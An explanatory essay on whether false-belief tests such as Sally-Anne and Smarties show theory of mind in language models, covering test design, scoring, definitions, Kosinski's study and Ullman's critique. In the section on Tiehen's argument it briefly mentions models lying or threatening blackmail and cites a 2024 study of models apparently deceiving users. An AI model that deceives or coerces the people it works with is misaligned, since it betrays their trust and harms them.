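# Can behavioural tests show whether a language model has theory of mind?

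## Theory of mind, the tests for it, and what a language model is given

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. For example, someone who sees a colleague pat an empty coat pocket at the front door might use it to conclude that the colleague thinks the keys are there. Psychologists have studied this ability since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children, and have settled on a small set of standard tests. Since 2017, computer scientists have rewritten those tests as short passages of text and given them to artificial neural networks. The most important of these networks now are large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models pass many of the tests, but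 researchers disagree about whether a pass means the same for a model as for a child. Part of the disagreement is about the tests themselves, which psychologists were debating long before anyone gave them to machines.

### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because an individual can use them to predict behaviour. They asked only whether the chimpanzee imputed mental states, not whether its theory was accurate or complete. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach some bananas and then chose between two photographs, one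 of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she had grasped what the actor wanted and knew.

Several philosophers replied that there was a gap, which Bloom and German (2000) explain simply in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose that one individual knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another looking for food. The first can predict, without thinking about anyone's beliefs, that the second will go to the basket, because the chocolate is there. As long as everybody's beliefs are true, predictions based on beliefs match predictions based on the facts, so a correct prediction is no evidence of which the predictor used. The two predictions differ only when the other individual has a false belief.

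That is why Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, looked to false belief. He gave an everyday example, which *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations* (Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett, 2016) retells. At a puppet show, Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children in the audience have seen Judy slip out, and they squeal with delight because they know that Punch has not.

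Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, proposed a similar test for Sarah, in which the chimpanzee would see someone turn a key, or sneak a box away behind a screen, while the actor was not looking. Bennett thought this could give strong evidence, though not proof. To predict the actor's behaviour correctly across many such changes, a chimpanzee would need very complex inferences if it reasoned about behaviour alone, but fairly simple ones if it reasoned about what the actor believed. The argument is only as good as the claim that reasoning about behaviour alone really is more complex.

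### The two classic tasks

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a false-belief task for children, a test in which the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes, not on how things are. Theirs was an unexpected transfer task, in which someone moves an object while a character is away. The best-known version is a simpler one that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

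The right answer is the basket. Psychologists take a child who points there to have understood that Sally's belief about where the marble is differs from the child's own, and that Sally will act on her belief. Children who answer wrongly usually point to the box. On the standard reading, they have answered according to where the marble really is, without considering what Sally missed.

A child who had not followed the story might point to either place, so Baron-Cohen and colleagues added two control questions, asking where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning. All 61 children in the study answered both correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right on both of two trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children were wrong on both. Those 16 pointed to where the marble really was, even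 on the second trial, when it was in the experimenter's pocket, so they were not pointing at random.

Age makes a large difference. In Wimmer and Perner's experiment, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, no child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of two stories, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Later studies broadly agree. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) report that children younger than four to five typically fail and give the true location instead.

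The unexpected contents task uses a container that holds something other than what its label or appearance suggests. The usual reference is Perner, Leekam and Wimmer's *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes the procedure. An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a British brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils, closes it and asks what the child first thought was inside. The right answer is Smarties, but about 70 per cent of three-year-olds say pencils.

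In another form of the task, which is the easiest to adapt for language models, the experimenter asks what someone who has not looked inside the container will think it holds. As with the marble, the answer "Smarties" suggests that the child can distinguish what a person believes from what is true, while "pencils" suggests that the child cannot, or at least did not.

### From puppets to text

Language models are usually given these tasks as written stories. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) produced an early set by generating thousands of stories from templates. In the false-belief story, Anne and Sally are in a kitchen with milk in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. The matching true-belief story leaves out Sally's departure, so she sees the move, and the right answer about her belief changes from the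 fridge to the pantry. A near-copy like this, in which the character knows the truth, is called a true-belief control. It catches any system that has only learned to name the first location.

A third story tests second-order beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs. Anne moves the milk while Sally is away, then leaves too. Sally returns and sees the milk in its new place, but Anne does not know this. Nematzadeh and colleagues asked four questions about each story, two of them control questions that Baron-Cohen and colleagues had used.

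| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The neural networks of 2018, which were much smaller than today's models and trained on these kinds of story, all failed to reach the required 95 per cent across the set. One of them did well on the question about what Anne thinks Sally will do, which people find harder, but often got the simpler question about Sally wrong. This is probably because the answer to Anne's question is the same word in both false-belief stories, while the answer to Sally's is not (see the table). When Nematzadeh and colleagues altered the data so that Sally's two answers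 also matched, which made one of them incorrect, the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The network seems to have been learning which word went with which type of story.

Modern language models work on a larger scale and don't need to be trained on the task first. Their input is still only a string of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the model turns each token into a list of numbers, adjusts those numbers layer by layer using the surrounding text, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

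The model reads that Sally walks out instead of seeing it happen, and it has to fill in whatever the tester leaves unsaid from what it learned in training. It is also tested only by interrogation, whereas Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett point out that Dennett wanted something natural and ideally wordless, like the squealing at the puppet show.

There are two ways to score what comes out. One uses the probabilities directly. The tester ends the story with an unfinished sentence, "Sally will look for the marble in the", and compares the probability of "basket" with that of "box":

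score = log P(basket | story) − log P(box | story)

A score above zero counts as a pass. Suppose a model gives "basket" a probability of 0.3 and "box" 0.1. The score is log 3, about 1.1, so the model passes, even though it gave the remaining 0.6 to words the tester did not consider. A model might also give "basket" a higher probability just because the word is common in such sentences. The true-belief control helps because this would raise the score in both stories, so the tester can look at how much the score changes between them.

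The other way is to ask the model a question, let it write an answer and mark that answer right or wrong. This is closer to how children are tested, and it lets a model work through the story in writing before answering, as many recent models do. But the score then also depends on whether the model follows the instructions and whether the marker recognises an oddly worded answer as correct, which have little to do with theory of mind. Scoring by probability avoids those problems, but it requires access to the probabilities, so researchers use it mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises a study of 41 such models by Trott and colleagues (2026), which contrasted questions with completions and found that larger models were more sensitive to what a character could be expected to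 know. The two methods can give different results for the same model, so a reported score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

### Competence and performance

A test answer shows performance, which is how well a system does on a given occasion, measured against a standard. Psychologists want to find out about competence, which is what the system can do under suitable conditions. An examiner who sees only the answers can overestimate or underestimate competence. A student who copies a whole algebra exam from a neighbour gets full marks but could not solve any of the equations alone. Another student, who solves such equations easily at home, panics in the exam hall and hands in a blank sheet.

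Some psychologists think that three-year-olds fail these tests for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. Bloom and German note that to answer correctly about Sally, a child has to follow two characters through a story, remember both places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. These are auxiliary demands, which a test makes in addition to the ability it is meant to measure. Memory seems to be one of them in the Smarties task. Barreau and Morton describe experiments in which children posted a picture of Smarties through a slot before they saw the pencils, and 86 per cent of them later recalled their mistaken belief correctly. Only 44 per cent did so among children who got real Smarties instead, and some of these children insisted that they had expected pencils even while they were eating the Smarties. Other psychologists are not persuaded.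 Alison Gopnik, whom Bloom and German quote, allowed that such results might show, at most, "fragile and fragmentary" understanding in some three-year-olds under some conditions.

Language models have improved quickly on the classic stories and more slowly on harder tests. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75 per cent of the false-belief tasks in a study by Michal Kosinski, about as many as six-year-olds do, though small changes to such stories could still make models of that period fail. Current models pass the short classic stories. On *OmniToM* (2026), which tests whether models can set out characters' beliefs explicitly, GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on false-belief stories, depending on the feature of the beliefs being tested, and as low as 73 on some other kinds of story.

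*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) covers a different skill, planning and acting to bring about a belief in someone else. On its false-belief tasks, the published differences between participants imply success rates of about 80 per cent for GPT-5, 55 per cent for people and 36 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores probably understate the best models' abilities at the end of 2026.

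Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how passing the Sally-Anne task came to be treated as being able to attribute false beliefs, and that ability as having theory of mind. Each of those steps needs an argument. We need to ask what a model's correct answer, that Sally will look in the basket, shows about its abilities, and whether the wrong answer, that she will look in the box, shows that it lacks the ability.

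Bloom and German thought that success was informative in children and animals, but that failure was not necessarily so. A two-year-old or a chimpanzee that passed would be "big news". Unlike a two-year-old, a language model has very probably been trained on many descriptions of the Sally-Anne test, so a pass may be much weaker evidence of theory of mind in a model.

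## What it would mean for a language model to have theory of mind

Passing a test is evidence of an ability only if we have said what the ability is, and researchers who test language models often haven't. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that computer scientists have tried to build and measure theory of mind in machines without defining it. Hu and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement about models. Some researchers credit a model with theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people, while others also require it to reach those answers the way people do. Other standards are stricter or looser, and the same test score can settle the question under one standard but be almost worthless as evidence under another.

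### The same answers or the same process

Hu and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Let A be the actions an observer sees, and M the mental states the observer attributes to whoever performed them. In the Sally-Anne story, A includes Sally putting the marble in the basket and leaving, and M is her belief that it is still there. People get from A to M by some mental process f, so f(A) = M. A language model that is given a description of the same actions produces an attribution M′ by its own process f′.

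A model has theory of mind on the behaviour-matching standard if M′ = M, whatever computation connects its inputs to its outputs. The computation-matching standard requires that f′ = f. Hu and colleagues compare this difference to multiplication, where a model might get the right products by using a procedure it has learned or by looking them up in a table.

For someone who accepts behaviour-matching, a test is a sample of the behaviour in question. If a model answers fifty stories as people do, the only remaining doubt is whether the fifty were a fair sample. That is a serious doubt, because people use theory of mind in too many ways for anyone to test them all. Oddly, the standard also compares a model's answers with people's answers rather than with the correct ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Winnie Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order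 questions (what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, and so on through six levels). Strictly, M′ differs from M there, but nobody would count that against GPT-4. In practice, researchers who use this standard seem to mean "at least as accurate as people".

On the computation-matching view, a score is only indirect evidence, because many different processes would give the same answers to any fifty stories. Comparing f′ with f is also hard because psychologists don't agree on what f is. Cuzzolin lists three leading accounts. In theory-theory, people have something like a scientific theory of how minds work. In simulation theory, they ask what they themselves would do in the other person's place. In modular theories, the brain has a specialised mechanism for understanding minds. Hu and colleagues add that people may sometimes infer mental states directly from visible features,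 without a theory or simulation.

Even if psychologists settled on one account, we would still have to decide how alike two processes must be to count as the same. No language model matches a person neuron by neuron, but every model that passes the tests will match if we describe the process only as taking in a story and producing a belief. The useful comparisons are at a level of detail between these, such as whether the system keeps a separate record of what Sally has seen and works out her belief from that.

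Hu and colleagues still think that researchers should study the process, because it determines what the model will answer when given a story that nobody has tried, which should matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour. They also use the distinction to explain why published results seem to conflict. Most favourable studies show that M′ = M on some set of tasks, while most unfavourable ones alter the tasks to show that f′ is not f, and both findings can be true of the same model.

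### A theory in the strict sense

Hu and colleagues mention a third claim researchers sometimes have in mind, that a language model uses the same process as people and that this process is a theory. Here, an observer with a theory has a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, also require a theory, but it need not be the human one. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and an observer with this model uses the same principles to predict and explain what others do.

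They propose three marks by which to recognise such a model. It is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and the costs of acting in a systematic way, and abstract if it works equally well when the subject changes from, say, fruit in a basket to films at a festival. The third mark, consistency, means that predictions and explanations come from the same model. If they do, and if the system reasons by the rules of probability, then for a mental state m, an action a and whatever else it knows about the person's mind, n:

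P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Suppose a system gives Sally a 0.9 chance of going to the basket if she thinks the marble is there and a 0.2 chance if she thinks it is in the box, and treats the two beliefs as equally likely beforehand. Given that she went to the basket, the system should give a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, that she thinks the marble is there. If it gives 0.5, it is not using the same model to infer beliefs from actions as it uses to predict actions from beliefs. Muchovej and colleagues also allow a looser check, which accepts any explanation from which the system would have predicted the action.

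A theory can have all three marks and be wrong. For example, a system's theory might be that people always search where they think an object is not. It would predict that Sally will go to the box, and if she went to the basket, it would infer that she thought the marble was in the box. It would fail every Sally-Anne test and still have a theory of mind in this sense. Muchovej and colleagues accept this kind of result because they think theories of mind differ between children and adults, between humans and other primates, and to some extent between cultures. Premack and Woodruff likewise left accuracy aside when they tested Sarah.

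By this standard, matching people's answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a theory of mind. Muchovej and colleagues concluded, roughly, that GPT-4o matched people's answers without having such a theory, based on tests run in November 2024.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to including any inner model in the definition. They argue that we should define a capability by the problem it solves, whatever the method. Requiring an explicit model would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, methods with and without a model of the world can express the same behaviours. This is a good reason not to treat a theory as necessary for any particular performance, but it concerns only what a system without a theory could do in principle. Such a system might still fail to learn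 the right behaviour from the examples it gets, or fail to maintain it in unfamiliar situations, which is why Muchovej and colleagues care about theories.

### The intentional stance

Dennett, whose puppet-show example helped to start research on false belief, also had an account of what it is to have beliefs at all. It first appeared in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and gives inner workings a much smaller role. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to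 act accordingly.

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Attributing beliefs has to give us predictions that we could not get as easily without them, which rules out objects such as a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but we already knew that and made up the beliefs to fit.

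On this view, we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, asks the caller about bringing the boss home to dinner and tells the caller to pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, including those that let the driver avoid collisions on the way. If they never think of us as having beliefs, they miss a pattern that is really there.

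Theory of mind requires more than having beliefs. On this view, a model has theory of mind if we predict it best by supposing that it has beliefs about what others believe. We could say of any chess computer that it thinks its opponent wants to take its rook, but this adds nothing if beliefs about the board alone predict its moves just as well. The comparison is closer with a language model. We could suppose that it has a belief about where Sally thinks the marble is, or only that it names the place where Sally last saw the marble. Both predict the right answer in the standard story, but they predict different answers if Anne telephones Sally to say that she has moved the marble.

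*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a view of this kind to models' own beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, a system has such states if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well, including what it would have done in other circumstances. The paper argues that anyone who gives the view some credence should become somewhat more confident that language models have these states, but it does not try to prove the view itself.

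However, the stance is harder to use on models than on people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts much the same definition but notes that a change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief we attribute to a model may therefore not last into the next conversation, whereas one we attribute to a person usually helps us predict what they will do tomorrow.

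Others justify talk of a model's beliefs by its usefulness alone. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that such talk helps people phrase requests, make sense of errors and judge how far to trust an answer. They add that scientists may reasonably decline to talk this way if it fits badly with other theories, such as those that tie mental states to brain activity. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is more cautious. It argues that saying a phone thinks we are in the car park is harmless because nobody takes it seriously, but that people more easily forget such talk is shorthand when the machine can hold a conversation.

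According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), there is no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have the intentionality we attribute to them. Dennett would question what "genuinely" adds. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as saying that we can decide whether a computer is an intentional system without asking whether it really has beliefs. By 1981 he had gone further and held that if we can successfully predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, there is no further question about whether it really has them.

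### Predicting other people and adapting to them

Most tests ask a model what somebody else thinks or will do. Riemer and colleagues call success at this literal theory of mind, and measure it by the distance between what a partner did and what the model predicted. They contrast it with functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to the partner. They measure that by regret over T rounds of interaction:

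regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward it would have got from the best possible response to that partner.

Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always played the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays Rock, always playing Paper scores 1 a round, while playing at random averages 0 and so has a regret of 1 a round. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, predicted the partner's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. Its regret was 0.97 a round, almost as bad as playing at random. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05.

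We usually assume that people who can predict what will happen will act on that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls models' failure to do so a "knowing-doing gap". A model can also act well without predicting well. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, had a regret of only 0.07 a round but predicted its partner's move correctly just 64 per cent of the time. These models are from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may well be better at both predicting and acting, but the results show that neither ability guarantees the other.

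It is less clear whether either measure has much to do with minds. Nobody needs to think about beliefs to notice that a partner who has played Rock fifty times will probably play it again. In the same experiment, a simple program that counted past moves predicted 97.4 per cent of the partner's moves and had a regret of 0.08. Riemer and colleagues could accept this, because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour. Their proposal is best understood as a broader form of behaviour-matching, which counts what a model does as well as what it says about others. A harder game, in which the partner acts on mistaken information, would bring their proposal closer to what psychologists mean by the term.

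Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, describe two steps that question-and-answer tests also leave out. Before reasoning about someone's beliefs, a person has to notice that the situation calls for it and decide how many levels of "she thinks that he thinks" to consider. Wagner and colleagues find that many tests cover only the reasoning that follows. A model that reads "Where will Sally look for her marble?" hardly has to notice that Sally's beliefs matter, because the question directs it to Sally.

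### An argument that models cannot have it

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks that we can answer the question without looking at test scores. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues as follows:

1. Theory of mind is a causal theory, made up of principles such as "fear causes flight".
2. Language models cannot learn or understand causal relations.
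3. Therefore, language models do not have theory of mind.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the claim about causal relations, Tiehen uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between what we can learn by observing and what we can learn by intervening. Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. When the church had held prayers for rain within the past month, the chance of rain on any one day was 71 per cent higher than otherwise. The economists who studied the records think this is because long dry spells in that region tend both to end in rain and to make people pray, rather than because prayer causes rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but it does not follow that P(rain | do(prayer)) is also higher, where "do" means that someone intervenes by praying regardless of the weather.

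The records fit both explanations, and more records of the same kind would not help. A learner can choose between them only if it starts with some assumptions about causes. In Pearl's view, standard neural networks start with none and learn only which things occur together. If he is right, a language model cannot learn the concept of a belief as a cause of actions, because it has no concept of causation to build on.

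The premise that theory of mind is a causal theory is still debated. If simulation theory is true, people predict what Sally will do by imagining themselves in her place, without needing a causal theory, so a model's lack of one would not show that it lacked the ability. Tiehen sets simulation theory aside and suggests that readers who doubt theory-theory consider what would follow if it were true. That is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. Anyone who defines theory of mind by behaviour will also reject the premise.

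The premise that models cannot learn about causes seems more vulnerable. Pearl's point is convincing for a learner that has only a record of when people prayed and when it rained. But language models also learn from explanations of why droughts end and from descriptions of the results of interventions, such as reports of medical trials and accounts of what happened when somebody changed something. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only how words like "cause" are distributed in such text. Whether that is all it learns is an empirical question. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a network that learned only from lists of moves in a board game and came to represent the positions on the board, which it had never been given. This doesn't refute Pearl, because a board position is not a causal law, but it does show that a network trained on surface patterns can represent more than those patterns.

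Models such as DeepSeek-R1 now learn partly by trying out answers and getting rewards for those that work, which is a limited form of intervention. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl about what models can learn about causes, but assumes Pearl's view to see where it leads.

Tiehen still has to explain why models do well on the tests. People cannot see another person's pain, so they must infer it as the hidden cause of crying. But in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the words "pain" and "crying" are equally visible. A model could learn how such words go together and answer correctly without any idea of a hidden cause. This is only a possible explanation, so Tiehen adds an argument from behaviour. A system that really understood minds would constantly use that understanding to plead, bargain, threaten and lie in pursuit of its goals,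 and Tiehen finds little sign of this in models.

Tiehen recognises that evidence could refute that part of the argument. If models regularly lied or threatened blackmail to achieve a goal, Tiehen would find this "far more compelling" than any test score. Tiehen discusses two incidents, both from 2023, and finds them unconvincing, but grants in a footnote that a 2024 study of models apparently deceiving their users is relevant. A model might also understand people well but not manipulate them, because its training discouraged manipulation or because it had nothing to gain.

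### One model, several verdicts

A hypothetical model answers every Sally-Anne question correctly, including the true-belief controls, with any characters, objects and places, but nobody knows how it does so. The table gives the verdict on this model under each standard, followed by Tiehen's.

| Standard | Does the model have theory of mind? | What could change or settle the verdict |
|---|---|---|
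| Behaviour-matching | Yes, for stories of this kind | Its answers to other kinds of question |
| Computation-matching | Unknown | Evidence about its process and about people's |
| Causal theory | Unknown | Whether it can explain actions as well as predict them, and in unfamiliar settings |
| Intentional stance | Yes, if no simpler description predicts its answers as well | Stories in which the rival descriptions predict different answers |
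| Functional theory of mind | Unknown | Whether it acts on what it predicts |
| Tiehen's argument | No | Evidence that models can learn about causes |

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether the model can handle a story in which Anne telephones Sally, and whether people predict each other using a causal theory. Researchers can investigate these questions without agreeing on a definition of theory of mind.

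Suppose two researchers look inside the model and find that it keeps a list of where each character last saw each object, and uses the list to answer questions. They also work out exactly which stories this method gets right and wrong. One researcher says the model attributes beliefs to Sally, and the other says it only keeps a list. If they expect the same answers from the model in every case, and agree about how people answer such questions, they are disagreeing about what to call the model's method.

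The choice of words still matters to anyone who hears only the conclusion. Muchovej and colleagues note that saying a model has theory of mind implies that its judgements about people will be reasonable even in situations far from its training. A researcher who means only that the model answers Sally-Anne questions correctly has no grounds for that claim.

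## What a pass shows

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University ran what is probably the best-known test of false belief in language models. He posted the paper in February 2023 as *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, revised it several times after criticism, and published it in the journal PNAS in 2024 under the more cautious title *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The revised test blocked some easy ways of passing, and the older models' scores fell a long way as a result.

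### Kosinski's forty tasks

A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 unexpected contents tasks and 20 unexpected transfer tasks. In one contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to complete two separate sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the other, Sam calls a friend and says what the bag is full of, and the right continuation is "chocolate" because that is what Sam believes.

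Each task also had three true-belief controls. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label correctly says "popcorn", or a cousin calls to say the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes the cousin. In one transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. In the controls, John sees the move, or Mark tells him about it by phone, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. A model that only names the place where John last saw the cat would fail the phone control.

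Kosinski then reversed all four stories, so that there was also a bag of chocolate with a "popcorn" label. This made eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model had to get all sixteen right to solve one task.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks (90 per cent of the contents tasks and 60 per cent of the transfer tasks). GPT-3.5 and davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022, solved 20 per cent each, and the smallest and oldest models solved none.

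These rules were much stricter than the original ones. In the March 2023 version, davinci-002, a model from January 2022, solved 70 per cent of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. In the revised study it solved 5 per cent. Davinci-003's score fell from 90 per cent to 60 when Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20 when he also counted the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 per cent to 75.

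Kosinski compared GPT-4 to six-year-olds, but the comparison is loose. The children's average comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. GPT-4 had to give sixteen correct answers before a single task counted as solved, a stricter standard than researchers usually apply to children. However, it was also trained on far more stories than any six-year-old has heard.

### From the score to the ability

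To get from GPT-4's score to the conclusion that it has theory of mind, we need an argument like this one:

1. The model answered these stories correctly.
2. It would also answer other stories of the same kind correctly.
3. It gets the answers by working out what the characters believe.
4. Anything that can work out what characters believe in such stories has theory of mind.

The score itself is not in doubt. Whether the model would do as well on other stories depends partly on how well the tasks sample them. Forty varied tasks with controls are a reasonable sample, although Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, soon found altered stories that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

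The last step, from passing false-belief stories to having theory of mind in general, is a large one. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most research on theory of mind in machines has used false-belief tests. *ToMBench* (2024) tested a wider range of abilities. GPT-4 did better than people on the false-belief items, but across all the abilities it averaged 75.3 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for people. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 reached adult level on higher-order questions. That doesn't show that it matches people on the other abilities, because a model could be good at such questions and still be bad at, say, noticing that someone is embarrassed.

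Most of the dispute has been about whether a model gets its answers by working out what the characters believe. Kosinski gave a general reason to expect this in an interview with PsyPost (2025). He argued that what people write depends on their reasoning, personality and emotions, so a model that predicts their next word must also model those processes. "Must" seems too strong. Modelling the writer's mind would certainly help with prediction, but so would knowing which words tend to follow which, and we cannot tell from the argument how much of a model's success comes from either.

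### The dilemma and Ullman's reply

In Ullman's paraphrase, the early version of Kosinski's paper presented critics with a dilemma. If we accept that the standard tests measure theory of mind, we should concede that models which pass them have it. If we deny that models have it, we need to re-examine the tests and perhaps give them up. Ullman reports that Kosinski took the first option. Kosinski was later more guarded. The PNAS abstract refers to a "ToM-like ability" that may have emerged, and a revision from early 2024 leaves readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind.

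Ullman thinks we can keep using the tests on people and still doubt a machine that passes them, because what we infer from behaviour depends on what else we know about how the behaviour was produced. If a recording connected to a simple detector wishes us a nice day, we can ignore it, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing. A child has had orders of magnitude less language to learn from than a model, so it has had less opportunity to learn the answers without theory of mind. We also know more about how people solve such problems than about how models do.

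Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, give a closer parallel. To test whether an animal recognises itself, psychologists mark its forehead with a red dot and put the animal in front of a mirror. The animal passes if it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would be no reason to stop using the test with children.

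Kosinski objects to comparisons between neural networks and machines that follow simple instructions. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator follows instructions for doing exactly what the neuron did. He thinks the replica would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind, even though no operator would. Theory of mind must therefore appear somewhere between one such room and the whole brain, and a language model might already be past that point.

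This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no machine could have theory of mind, but Ullman expects that any human mental ability can in principle be reproduced in silicon. The thought experiment does not show whether GPT-4 is past the point in question, so we still need to know how strongly its test score supports the claim that it has theory of mind.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes's rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should change our confidence:

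posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

The prior odds are the odds we give, before seeing the result, that the system has the ability. The posterior odds are the odds we should give afterwards. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of a pass if the system has the ability divided by the probability of a pass if it does not.

Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that we think a child is equally likely to have or lack theory of mind. Children who have it pass a test with probability 0.9, and children who lack it pass with probability 0.1. A pass is 9 times as likely if the child has theory of mind, so it raises the probability that the child has it from 50 to 90 per cent. Now suppose we start with the same even odds for a model, which would also pass with probability 0.9 if it had theory of mind, but with probability 0.8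 if it did not, because the task may have been in its training data. A pass is now only 1.125 times as likely if the model has theory of mind, so it raises the probability from 50 to about 53 per cent.

Ullman can escape the dilemma because it arises only if a test is equally informative for everyone, and a test's likelihood ratio depends partly on who takes it. For example, an optician's chart is a good test of eyesight, except for someone who has memorised the letters.

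Ullman also recommends presuming strongly that models lack theory of mind, partly because people readily see minds where there are none. The table shows the effect of starting from a prior probability of 10 per cent instead of 50, and adds a third made-up case in which the model gets new stories with true-belief controls. This version of the test is harder to pass, especially without theory of mind.

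| Illustrative case | P(pass), with ability | P(pass), without ability | Ratio | Result from 50% | Result from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, classic story | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| Model, classic story | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 11% |
| Model, new stories with controls | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 73% | 23% |

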